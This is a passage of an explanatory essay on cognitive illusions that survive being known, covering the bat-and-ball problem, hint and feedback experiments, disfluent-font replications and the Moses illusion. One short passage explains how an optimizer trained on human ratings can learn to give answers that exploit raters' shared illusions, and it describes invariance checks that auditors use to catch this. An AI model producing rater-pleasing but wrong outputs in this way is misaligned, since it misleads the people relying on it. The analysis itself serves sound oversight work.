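# Cognitive illusions that persist when they are known and re-presented

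## What does it mean for an error to survive being known?

The bat-and-ball problem is a short arithmetic puzzle that psychologists use to study errors of judgment. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, and many people give that as their answer. It is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

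The puzzle requires only school algebra, but many university students get it wrong. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) cited data collected by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered incorrectly. Psychologists call a wrong answer that comes to mind first, as 10 cents does here, a lure.

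An error that survives being known resembles a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outward, and the line with the splayed fins looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both lines. *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis* (Mugg, 2013) describes viewers as believing that the lines are equal but being unable to help seeing them as different.

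A cognitive illusion is the counterpart of this in thinking, a systematic error of judgment, memory or reasoning that most people make in the same direction on the same item. People who get the price of the ball wrong mostly answer 10 cents, whereas people who slip in a long division give many different answers. An error doesn't have to last to count as a cognitive illusion. Some may vanish as soon as someone points them out, and only experiments can show which ones do.

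Reasoning errors are harder to check than the illusion with the lines. A ruler gives a measurement that doesn't depend on how the lines look, so someone who has used it will report them as equal even if they still look unequal. A reasoning problem can only be checked by more reasoning. To check the 10-cent answer, a person has to add $1.10 and 10 cents with the same attention that just failed to catch the mistake, so the belief can stay wrong along with the impression.

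### What persists

Saying that an error persists can mean three things: the wrong answer is still tempting to a person who no longer gives it, the person still gives it, or the person still gives it despite being able to state the rule that shows it is wrong.

In *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blogger who has long known the solution still feels the pull of the wrong answer: "I know the correct answer but cannot see it." The blogger then stares at the problem for a minute or so. The blogger feels no such pull from the other two puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, the three-question test that Frederick built around such lures. In one of them, a patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half (the lure is 24 and the answer is 47). After enough work with pictures of the bat and ball problem, the blogger reports finding the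 right answer obvious. One such picture puts the bat's price at 105 cents, halfway between the bat plus the ball (110) and the bat minus the ball (100). This is one person's introspection, but it suggests that the strength of a lure depends on who is looking and what they have practised.

The psychologist Steven Sloman gave the classic statement of the lasting pull in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996). He argued that people reason both by association and by rules, and that rule-based reasoning can suppress associative reasoning but not completely inhibit it. His main evidence was what he called simultaneous contradictory belief, in which a person holds two incompatible answers to one question at the same time. He used "belief" loosely. As Mugg reports the definition, a feeling that a response is appropriate counts, even if it is too weak to act on.

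Sloman's favourite case was the Linda problem, which Kahneman devised with Amos Tversky. People read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some trials more than 80% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sloman wrote that he could follow the argument and accept it, yet still sense that the feminist bank teller was more probable because he could imagine her more easily. He asked five colleagues whether this was like the Müller-Lyer lines, where people still see the illusion when they know it is one, or like the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways but never both at once. All five said it was like the Müller-Lyer lines.

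Mugg is not persuaded, with some reason. Reports from psychologists who know the theory are weak evidence for it, and a person who alternates between two answers might give much the same report as one who holds both at once. Mugg proposes a behavioural test: if people who have accepted the right answer must keep suppressing the wrong one, the effort should leave them more mentally depleted than people who never accepted it. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, raise a different objection. They estimate that about 30 to 40% of readers take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement, and for those readers choosing the longer description is sensible. That defence is harder to make for the bat-and-ball problem. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, list undisputed correct answers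 among the advantages of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

Some measurements do not depend on introspection. Shtulman and Young (2023), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, report that people verify counterintuitive scientific statements such as "bubbles have weight" more slowly and less accurately than closely matched ones. In the other direction, Stupple and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who answered 10 cents were less confident in their answer. Both findings suggest that an answer a person did not give can still affect their response time or confidence, which is the part of Sloman's claim that matters for persistence. Neither finding proves that anyone holds two beliefs at the same instant.

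A person can feel drawn to a wrong answer and still answer correctly, so researchers can measure persistence as the share of people who still give the wrong answer after a stated re-presentation. A re-presentation is the same question repeated, reworded, reordered, given with a warning or a hint, or put in another numerical format. Each persistence figure applies only to the re-presentation that produced it. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 reworded versions of the bat-and-ball problem, and 38 people were mostly wrong from start to finish. Persistence was therefore 61% after repetition with new wording, but this figure doesn't show what effect a hint would have had.

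Some people make an error even though they know the rule it breaks. Kahneman recalls that his first paper with Tversky dealt with statistically sophisticated researchers whose intuitive estimates were strikingly insensitive to sample size, despite their thorough knowledge of the relevant principles. He and Tversky noticed the same failing in themselves, and they noticed that scientists routinely relied on such intuitions to decide how large a real study should be. Stupple and colleagues argue, however, that some people lack the numerical skill needed for the bat-and-ball puzzle. When these people answer 10 cents, their error reflects a gap in knowledge. An experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that a person knew the rule before concluding that the error survived knowledge of it.

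### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the swapped question

Kahneman explains these errors with two modes of thought. Fast thinking (System 1) is automatic, effortless and hard to control, while slow thinking (System 2) takes effort and can follow rules. Fast thinking produces involuntary impressions. Judgments are explicit and intentional, and Kahneman holds that slow thinking always plays some part in them, if only by accepting an impression. A wrong answer therefore requires both a misleading impression and a check that did not happen or did not work. A person who measures the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler still sees them as unequal but can judge their lengths correctly.

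In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that misleading impressions come from attribute substitution. A person who has to assess one attribute of a thing instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. In the bat-and-ball problem, people seem to drop the words "more than the ball" and read that the bat costs $1.00. Subtracting that from $1.10 leaves 10 cents, which would be the right answer if the bat did cost $1.00.

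Kahneman's lecture describes a strict test of the idea. People read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly graduate student whose writing was dull, with flashes of science fiction. Some ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Others estimated how many students each field had. Graduate students in psychology then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them, knowing that the sketch was based on personality tests of dubious validity. With evidence that poor, their rankings should have followed the size of the fields. The researchers had written the sketch so that Tom tended to resemble students in the smaller fields more (a rank correlation of −0.65 between resemblance and size), and the likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly (0.97).

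Kahneman argues that people in such experiments understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one, and that when they do notice, they adjust the answer or abandon it. If so, re-presenting the problem in a way that makes the substitution visible should reduce the error. People who keep the tempting wrong answer after someone has shown them the substitution are a problem for the theory.

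If people gave the lure only because they did not bother to think, wrong answers should come faster than right ones. Stupple and colleagues timed 391 undergraduates on the Cognitive Reflection Test and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. For two of the three puzzles, the predicted difference in time between the lure and the correct answer did not appear. They suggest that some people may spend the extra time finding reasons for the lure. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Byrd describes a large set of experiments by Andrew Meyer and Frederick in which people were often quite aware of how they reached 10 cents, which is not what one expects of automatic thought. People may therefore think of the lure quickly but still reason about it at length before writing it down.

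The two-response method separates people's first answer to a problem from the answer they give after time to reflect. In Raoelison and De Neys's version, participants saw the first sentence of a problem for two seconds, then had two seconds to memorise a pattern of four crosses in a three-by-three grid. The full problem then appeared with four possible answers, and participants had five seconds to pick the first one that came to mind. Next, they picked out the pattern from among four, saw the problem again, and answered a second time with no deadline and nothing to remember. The deadline and memory load were meant to prevent deliberation, so the researchers excluded the 11% of trials on which someone missed the deadline or chose the wrong pattern. An error that people correct when they have time shows up as a wrong answer followed by a right one, while an error that survives reflection shows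 up as two wrong answers.

It is uncertain how well a deadline and a memory load prevent deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* acknowledges that there is no established threshold for either beyond which deliberation stops. The second study with the method simply tightened both, cutting the deadline from six seconds to five and a half and enlarging the pattern to be memorized to five crosses in a four-by-four grid.

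### Ways of showing the question again

Experimenters have re-presented the bat-and-ball problem and similar problems in many ways, listed below roughly from those that give the solver the least help to those that give the most.

1. Repetition puts the same question to the person again in the same words.
2. Surface rewording changes words, names, order or typeface and leaves the structure of the problem as it was. Raoelison and De Neys, for instance, wrote of 340 dogs and cats in a building, with 300 more dogs than cats. (There are 20 cats, and the lure is 40.)
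3. A warning tells people to take care, without saying which answer is the mistake.
4. A hint that the lure is wrong rules it out by name: the answer is not 10 cents.
5. Feedback comes after the person has answered and says whether that answer was right.
6. A format change expresses the same information in another structure, such as counts of people in place of percentages. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* passes on a reader's version of the puzzle in which a centred text 100 columns wide and its margins fill 110 columns, and the question is the width of one margin. Anyone can see that there are two margins to share the remaining 10.
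7. Stating the answer leaves nothing to work out. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces a version in which the prices are in whole dollars, the text gives the answer as $5, and people have only to enter a 5.

This order reflects how much each re-presentation reveals, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, found that feedback on the bat-and-ball problem had, on average, no significant effect beyond that of repetition, though a small number of people did improve. Yet changing only the names in a problem can help considerably. Association for Psychological Science's *A New Twist on a Classic Puzzle* describes an experiment with two cars that together cost $190,000, one of them $100,000 more than the other. The lure is $90,000 for the cheaper car, which sounds reasonable for a Ferrari and absurd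 for a Ford, and significantly more people solved the version with the Ford. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so this is a surface rewording by the definition above, but it gives people a reason to doubt the lure. Question order can matter too. Kahneman cites a survey in which students' happiness with their lives had a negligible correlation with how many dates they had been on in the last month. When the researchers asked about the dates first, the correlation rose to 0.66.

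Format changes are hard to rank for a different reason. They reveal nothing about the answer, but they may give the person an easier problem. Someone who gets the margins right may still say 10 cents when given the bat-and-ball problem again.

This matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. A rater is a person whose judgments of a system's outputs developers use to train or test it. An optimizer is a training process, or a system produced by one, that searches for outputs the rater will score highly. If raters share a cognitive illusion, an output that contains the lure can score better than a correct one, and nothing in the score will steer the optimizer away from it. An auditor who has no ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the rater's judgment, can still run an invariance check, which presents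 the same item in several ways and flags it if the rater's verdict changes. Kahneman calls invariance, the principle that irrelevant changes of description should not alter a preference, an essential aspect of rationality, so a verdict that changes with the wording is a fair sign of trouble. But passing the check doesn't show that the rater is right, because the same error may persist in every version the auditor presents.

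## Why do people answer ten cents after being told it is wrong?

If people answer 10 cents because they skip the words "more than the ball", drawing their attention to those words should correct their answer. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried this, and when it had little effect, they tried more direct methods. Their paper *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants and deals mainly with the bat-and-ball problem.

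An unpublished 2013 draft by Meyer, Spunt and Frederick, described in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, tested the mildest interventions. Putting "more than the ball" in bold type raised the share of correct answers from 24% to 29%, and printing two versions of the problem together raised it to 35%. The researchers also asked people to recall the question from memory. It was recalled correctly by 94% of those who had answered 5 cents and 61% of those who had answered 10. This difference suggests that misreading plays some part. But most people who answered 10 cents could still repeat the clause that rules it out, so misreading can't be the whole explanation unless they lost track of the clause while calculating and remembered it afterwards.

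If the bat costs $1.00 and the ball $0.10, the prices add up to $1.10, as they should, but differ by only $0.90 instead of $1.00. Nearly every adult can do both calculations, so Meyer and Frederick reasoned that people who answer ten cents either never check it or check and draw the wrong conclusion. If they never check, a warning should help. In five studies with 3,219 people, some participants saw the problem alone and others saw it with one of four warnings. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics that quotes the paper at length, gives the results. The simplest warning, that many people miss this problem, raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. Across all the studies and wordings, the effect ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17.

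One warning in the 2013 draft was that many solvers read too quickly and "actually answer a different question than the one that was asked", which is Kahneman and Frederick's theory of attribute substitution in plain words. The warnings raised the share of correct answers only from 45% to 50%.

### Ruling out the lure

When Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005, he thought noticing the mistake was the hard part. He wrote that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem" (quoted in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*). Telling people that the intuitive answer is wrong can test this claim, because they no longer have to notice the error themselves.

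Meyer and Frederick ran eight experiments of this kind with 7,766 people. In five of them, some participants saw the words "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" beside the blank and the others did not. The hint raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 23 points. In the other three, everyone first answered without the hint, then saw it and could revise, and the share of correct answers rose by 16 to 22 points. The hint helped more than the warnings did, but many people still answered incorrectly, including most people in some samples.

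Meyer and Frederick use the revision experiments to sort people into three groups. Reflective people answer 5 the first time. Careless people answer 10 and change to 5 after the hint that 10 is wrong. The people they call hopeless don't reach 5 even then. Hardly anyone who already has 5 would abandon it because of the hint, so the gain of 16 to 22 percentage points is roughly the careless group's share of everyone tested. The puzzle is usually taken to show that people who say 10 just didn't stop to think, which fits the careless group well but not the hopeless group.

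"Hopeless" is a harsh name for a group that is probably mixed. Meyer and Frederick define it to include both people who can't compute the answer and people who won't, and the hint doesn't separate them. Some give a different wrong number and others repeat 10. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, a summary of the same research, counts those who repeat 10 as a fourth group, the stubborn. The size of this group is uncertain. In the 2013 draft, 13% wrote 10 cents despite the hint, while *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of online participants stuck to that answer.

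There is good evidence that some of these people lack the means to solve the problem. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, told 5,325 people that the lures in all three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test were wrong and let them revise their answers. Only 2,145 of them, about 40%, solved all three. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* collects comments from puzzled readers that suggest one obstacle. One reader asks why the ball couldn't cost 4 cents or 3, since the bat would still cost more than $1. Someone who understands the problem that way thinks many prices fit, so learning that 10 cents is wrong gives them no reason to settle on 5.

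Meyer and Frederick therefore named the right answer. They used Google Consumer Surveys, a service that asks people a question before showing them the web content they came for, and changed the prices to $110 and $100. When they asked 2,002 people to consider whether the answer could be $5, 31% answered 5, more than double the usual rate for the problem, but over two-thirds were still wrong. Some of the gain may have come from being asked to consider any answer at all. In an online discussion of the paper, Meyer reports that asking people to consider 10, the lure, also raised the share of correct answers, from 13% to 19%.

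A person who has already decided that the bat costs $100 may consider $5 for the ball and reject it, because $100 and $5 add up to $105. To see that $5 works, they have to change their price for the bat as well as the ball.

In the last version, 1,001 people read that the answer was $5 and were asked to enter 5 in the blank, and 77% did. The other 23% did not, which is the paper's most quoted result and the hardest to interpret.

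### A check that lets near misses through

Meyer and Frederick propose that people do check their first answer, but only roughly, and accept it without completing the check if it is nearly right.

Let the bat and ball cost T together, and let the bat cost D more than the ball. A person who falls for the lure takes D as the price of the bat, which leaves T − D for the ball. These prices add up to T, but they differ by D − (T − D) = 2D − T instead of D. The difference is too small by T − D, which is the lure itself. With T = $110 and D = $100, the prices differ by $90, which is fairly close to $100, so someone who checks only roughly could easily miss the error. If the total stays the same but the bat costs only $60 more than the ball, the lure is $50 and the prices differ by $10 instead of $60, an error that even a rough check should reveal.

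Meyer and Frederick tested this by varying the price difference. As the difference shrank, the lure became a worse fit, people took longer, and the share who solved the problem rose from 14% to 57%. The equation has the same form throughout, so easier algebra doesn't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence for the approximate checker.

Another possible explanation for the result is that people were comparing the answer with what they knew about prices, as with the Ford and the Ferrari, and not with the conditions of the problem. A smaller price difference also makes the lure an odd price for a ball, since few people expect a ball to cost nearly as much as a bat. Even with the price difference that helped most, 43% of people were wrong.

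*Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* gives a second pair of questions that avoids the difficulty about prices. If 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, how many people smoke? Most people averaged 10 and 30 and answered 1 in 20. Only 7% gave the right answer, 1 in 15 (assuming equal numbers of men and women). When the question gave the men's rate as 3 in 30, 49% were right. People probably still took an average, but now they averaged 3 and 1 to get 2 in 30, which equals 1 in 15. The new format made the easy calculation come out right, so the improvement need not mean that anyone reasoned more carefully.

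The bat-and-ball problem with a smaller price difference is a different question with a different answer, so someone who solves it might still get the original wrong. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, based on an interview with Meyer, reports his view that the researchers could stop people from giving the intuitive wrong answer only by changing the question until the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible result. He expects the same kind of error in personal finance. Someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year pays $120, which looks like 20% interest. The effective annual rate is actually 41.3%, because the borrower repays most of the money before the year ends. Meyer predicts that people will stick with 20% even after someone explains this, though he is extrapolating from the puzzle.

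One experiment in the same article counts against the idea that people are simply imprecise. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. They asked another group to work out both prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most gave the same prices. Then they asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Three-quarters of those who had produced the $100 and $10 themselves said yes, but hardly anyone who had been given those prices did. People can evidently subtract 10 from 100 when they have no answer to defend. Meyer concludes that making the mistake corrupts the later reasoning that would have exposed it.

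However, the groups differed in more than who had produced the numbers. People who worked through the problem had just read that the bat costs $100 more than the ball, so when the researchers asked whether the prices differed by $100, some may have repeated what they had read without checking their own figures. It is less likely that the people who answered wrongly were simply bad at subtraction. Most of the solvers gave $100 and $10, so the other group must have included many people who would have given the same answer, and they had no trouble.

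Meyer and Frederick think this result has the marks of Sloman's simultaneous contradictory belief, because nobody who says that $1.00 and $0.10 differ by $1.00 can really believe it. They also compare it with the Einstellung effect, in which having already used a method blinds people to a feature of the task in front of them. The Einstellung effect seems the safer explanation for a yes to a question about subtraction, because it requires only that people have stopped examining the task, whereas Sloman's idea requires them to hold the right answer in some form while they give the wrong one.

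### Fifty versions, and the word "wrong"

Repetition gives people many chances to notice the mistake without anyone pointing it out. In Raoelison and De Neys's experiment with 50 reworded problems, 38 of the 62 people stayed mostly wrong. Another 14 (23%) got the first problem right after thinking it over and mostly stayed correct. The other 10 (16%) started with wrong answers and then worked out the solution for themselves, always before the twentieth problem and often much sooner. Since nobody learned later than that, it is doubtful that a hundred problems would have helped the rest.

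The people who did learn changed abruptly. Usually they got one problem wrong on the first answer and right on the second, and from then on even their first answers, given under the deadline and the memory load, were right. They can't have been repeating a number, because the quantities changed each time. They may have learned to halve the answer that came to mind, but they would also have had to recognize when to do so, because halving gives the wrong answer on the 50 control problems mixed in with the others. In a control problem, for example, a building has 340 dogs and cats, and 300 of them are dogs, so the first answer that comes to mind, 40, is correct.

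These fast correct answers bear on a dispute over whether people can solve the problem by intuition. Meyer is sceptical, because many of the "intuitive" solutions in such studies came late in a series, from people who could have been applying a method they had already worked out. Raoelison and De Neys's data largely support him. Only 5 of the 62 participants gave correct first answers from the start, and 17 of those who answered 5 cents when the bat-and-ball problem appeared at the end said they had seen it before.

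Practice may have slightly reduced doubt among people who kept giving the lure. People often take a little longer to give the lure than to answer a matching control problem, and psychologists treat the delay as a sign that they sense a conflict. Among participants who gave wrong answers after deliberation, the delay averaged 689 milliseconds on the first trial and 358 on the last. Raoelison and De Neys call this only a descriptive trend because the figures vary so much from person to person.

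In two studies, Janssen and colleagues tested whether feedback helps. Participants solved 15 standard problems and 15 control problems in three blocks, and half of them learned during the middle block whether each answer was right. One study had 50 participants and used multiple-choice answers, and the other had 80, who typed their own (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, conference poster). People slowed down after learning that they were wrong, which shows that they took in the feedback, but on average they did not improve significantly more than people who only repeated the problems. The few who did improve had already hesitated more over the standard problems before any feedback, and they spent longer thinking after a wrong answer.

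Participants received little feedback. If the blocks were equal in size, each person was told whether their answers were right on only five standard problems. With samples of 50 and 80, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. But the pattern matches what Meyer and Frederick found with their hint, which rules out the lure without offering another answer. Being told that 10 is wrong helps people who already half suspect it and can do the algebra. Others learn that they have made a mistake but not what it was. Most people do solve the problem after training that explains the solution.

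### The typeface that seemed to help

For some years psychologists believed in a much simpler remedy, printing the question in type that was hard to read. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of whom read it in clear black type and half in small, pale grey italics. The students with clear type solved 1.90 of the three puzzles on average, and those with grey italics solved 2.45. The researchers proposed that people mistook the effort of reading for a sign that the problems were difficult, and so thought harder. Kahneman included the finding in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to the statistics blog Statistical Modeling (2016), the economist Terence Burnham read Kahneman's description, tried the experiment on 20 students the same day and found no improvement.

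Burnham later joined Meyer, Frederick and others to pool the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across the 17 studies, 3,657 people who read clear type solved an average of 1.43 of the three puzzles, and 3,710 who read hard-to-read type solved 1.42. On the bat-and-ball problem alone, 42% and 41% answered correctly. The team also separately examined people who could solve all three puzzles once they had hints, because they had the most to gain from being prompted to think again. Before the hints, they averaged 2.46 with clear type and 2.45 with hard-to-read type.

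The original experiment showed no benefit on the bat-and-ball problem, which 80% of the students with clear type solved, against 75% of those with grey italics. The whole effect came from the puzzle about widgets (if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets?), which 4 of 20 students solved in clear type and 16 of 20 in grey italics. About half of Princeton students solve that puzzle in other samples, so the group with clear type probably did badly by chance. A further experiment at Dartmouth did find a benefit, and Meyer, in a correction to the blog post, then counted two positive results and 17 failures. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, whatever people's numerical skill.

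The hard-to-read type did slow people down, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four studies that measured response time. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people might have spent the extra time reading, wondering about the odd print, or justifying their first answer.

The claim that harder-to-read type helps people catch errors is still repeated, although the evidence for it has not held up. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, found it in a *Harvard Business Review* article on introducing AI tools at work, which recommended such type for transcription software. By November 2025 the original paper had 1,442 citations, while two papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139. Using harder-to-read type on a screen for checking an AI system's output would probably slow the checking without making it more accurate.

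### Were people paying attention?

Lack of effort might explain much of this, especially the "enter 5" result. Participants had to answer the question before they could see something they wanted to see, and they lost nothing by getting it wrong. An economics blogger at Marginal Revolution wished for a version that paid people for accuracy and wondered whether some participants were joking, but doubted that this explained the results.

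Meyer argues that the wrong responses were not random. Of the people who failed to enter 5, 80% typed 10, and they were about 18% of everyone who saw the question. To get 10, they had to find two three-digit numbers in the text and subtract one from the other, which is more work than copying the 5 from the line above the blank.

This rules out random typing, but a person who suspected a trick would respond the same way. Because a test question that supplies its own answer is odd, someone might take it for a trap, ignore the printed 5, do the sum independently, get 10 and think they had avoided it. That person has made the bat-and-ball error, but has not kept 10 after accepting that the answer is 5. The 23% therefore shows how readily people produce the lure themselves, but it is poor evidence that they keep it when information they trust contradicts it.

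The suspicion of a trick is a weaker objection to the results with warnings, because people who were warned to take more care did so. In one online sample, a warning raised the typical response time from 22 seconds to 33, while the share of correct answers fell from 34% to 25%. These people took half as long again and did no better, so they were not simply rushing. In another sample, the time rose from 21 seconds to 37 and the share correct from 43% to 52%. Raoelison and De Neys also used control problems as a safeguard. Participants answered 99% of these correctly when they had time to think. On the standard problems, nearly all of their errors were choices of the lure, whereas random guessing would have spread the errors over three wrong options.

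The error also appears on paper, with a researcher in the room. Among people who took the test in clear type in the typeface studies, the error rate on the bat-and-ball problem was 48% in a University of Michigan sample and 56%, 61% and 77% in three samples of New Haven residents, whom the researchers paid to come to a laboratory. Yale students did better, but between 19% and 39% of them still got it wrong.

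Many people who give the lure are sure of it, which is hard to reconcile with not caring. In *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome*, most of those who answered $10 reported complete certainty. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports a milder result for a wider set of problems with lures. People's confidence in their wrong answers was above the middle of the scale but below their confidence in correct answers to control problems. Meyer and Frederick offered Yale undergraduates a choice between $1 for certain and $2 if their answer was correct. Of the 22 who had made the usual error, 16 bet on their answer, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

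Inattention probably inflates the failure rates in the online surveys. Meyer concedes that paying people for accuracy would probably raise the share who entered 5 somewhat above 77%, but adds that payment might instead make more people think the printed answer was a trap. On the ordinary form of the problem, offering a month's salary has raised the share of correct answers by only about 13 points.

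## Why do people miss the wrong name in a question whose answer they know?

Most people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though most of them know that Noah took the animals in the Bible. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they use the same name for errors on similar questions, such as who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball, or which country Margaret Thatcher was president of.

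With the bat-and-ball problem, it was unclear how many of the people who said 10 cents could have worked out the right answer. The Moses illusion is easier to interpret because avoiding it requires knowledge of a fact but no calculation. An experimenter can ask afterwards who took the animals onto the Ark and exclude the errors of anyone who doesn't say Noah. The Moses illusion also persists in a different way. Someone who has just heard that the name is wrong is unlikely to answer "two" again, but may well miss the wrong name in the next question.

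Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable, and included four Moses-type questions. Participants gave the illusory answer to these 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", for participants to judge true or false. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. Putting the name first may have drawn attention to it, but participants also no longer had to find an answer. According to a table of two decades of such experiments in Büttner's thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002), they also worked from a booklet, whereas the first group had seen each question on a computer for five seconds. Büttner later compared questions with statements directly and also found more illusory answers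 to questions, but sentence length and the position of the name within a statement made no significant difference.

In a third study that varied the name, people missed the wrong name about a third of the time when it was close in meaning to the right one, but an unrelated name, Nixon, removed the illusion. People missed names that only sounded similar 13.5% of the time on average, but Büttner notes that almost nobody missed three of the four, while 53% missed the fourth. Using Nixon makes the question easier, as a smaller price difference does for the bat-and-ball problem, so a person who rejects Nixon might still accept Moses.

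### How a near match gets through

Lynne Reder and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-supported explanation, partial matching. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) argue that memory has to tolerate imperfect matches. People are often asked about a fact in different words from the ones they learned, and a friend doesn't look exactly the same from one day to the next. A memory search that accepted only perfect matches would keep failing.

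On this account, a person finds the answer by matching the question's terms to memory. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" lead to the stored story, which contains the number two. The person also checks whether the question's terms overlap enough with that story, and how much overlap is enough depends on the situation. As Song and Schwarz (2008) point out in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Moses and Noah are both Old Testament characters who received commands from God related to water. That is enough overlap for the person to miss the wrong name and answer "two". Nixon, a modern politician, overlaps too little with the story, so the person notices that his name is wrong.

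Park and Reder (2004) later described the check as having two passes. The second, a careful inspection that can identify the wrong word, happens only if the person notices a possible mismatch in the first. People often miss a name closely related to the right one, such as Moses in place of Noah, because they notice no mismatch in the first pass.

Whether people notice a wrong word seems to depend on how well it fits the whole scene, as well as on how similar two names are. In experiments that Büttner tabulates, Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the question described a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it described a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so they scrutinize the word "survivors" less.

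A simpler explanation than partial matching is that people notice the wrong name and politely overlook it, since the questioner obviously means Noah. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 with two sets of instructions. Under the literal instructions, participants had to answer "can't say" if a question contained a wrong name. Under the gist instructions, they had to ignore the wrong name and answer "two". If people always noticed the wrong name, they should have found the literal task easier, because the gist task adds the step of ignoring it. But participants were faster and more accurate on the gist task. In one experiment, 76% of answers were correct under the gist instructions and 57% under the literal ones.

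This argument assumes that people remembered and followed their instructions. The true-or-false experiments depend less on that assumption and support the same conclusion. People still mark a statement about Moses and the Ark as true, even though doing so doesn't help a questioner who misspoke.

People seem to read the name even when they don't notice that it is wrong. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each word. When people missed a wrong name, they had looked at it for at least as long as when they caught it. Difficulty recalling the right name doesn't explain the error either. In other experiments, participants first studied the relevant facts, including that Noah took the animals. They then answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they still gave illusory answers to 31% of the distorted questions, compared with 35% without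 the study session.

Deeper knowledge of a subject may reduce the illusion more than a quick reminder does. Cantor and Marsh found in 2017 that experts are less susceptible to it. One possible reason is that experts know more facts that distinguish a name from related ones, so fewer wrong names seem close enough to the right one to go unnoticed.

### Pointing at the wrong name

If people miss the wrong name because they attend to it too little, drawing their attention to it should help. Brédart and Modolo (1988) worded some statements so that the name stood out ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark"). People missed the wrong name in 9.2% of these statements, compared with 34.1% when the wording stressed something else.

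Kamas and colleagues doubted that this showed better detection. A person who becomes more suspicious of every statement will also reject more false ones, and Brédart and Modolo's design couldn't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires sound questions as well as distorted ones, so Kamas and colleagues measured both hits (the share of distorted questions to which a person answered "can't say") and false alarms (the share of sound questions that got the same answer). Growing suspicion raises both rates, while better detection raises hits relative to false alarms. From the two rates they calculated a sensitivity score for each person, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

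In their first experiment, participants studied each fact for at least five and a half seconds before the questions began. The facts had the name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind"), the answer in capitals ("TWO") or no capitals. The illusion rates were 24%, 33% and 29% respectively, but sensitivity did not differ significantly. Seeing the right name in capitals seems mainly to have made people readier to call a question distorted.

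Next, the researchers asked some participants only to press one button for distorted questions and another for normal ones, without answering them. These participants took longer than those who also had to answer, but they missed 38% of the wrong names, compared with 37% for those who answered. The comparison is imperfect because the participants who didn't answer had no way to say that they didn't know. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people miss Moses because they are busy retrieving the number two.

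The most direct help was to print the wrong name in capitals, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?" Over two experiments, this cut the illusion rate from 34% to 25%. Sensitivity rose this time, from 0.79 to 0.83 in one experiment and from 0.83 to 0.86 in the other, but people also became more suspicious. In the first of the two, they wrongly called 9% of sound questions unanswerable, up from 4%.

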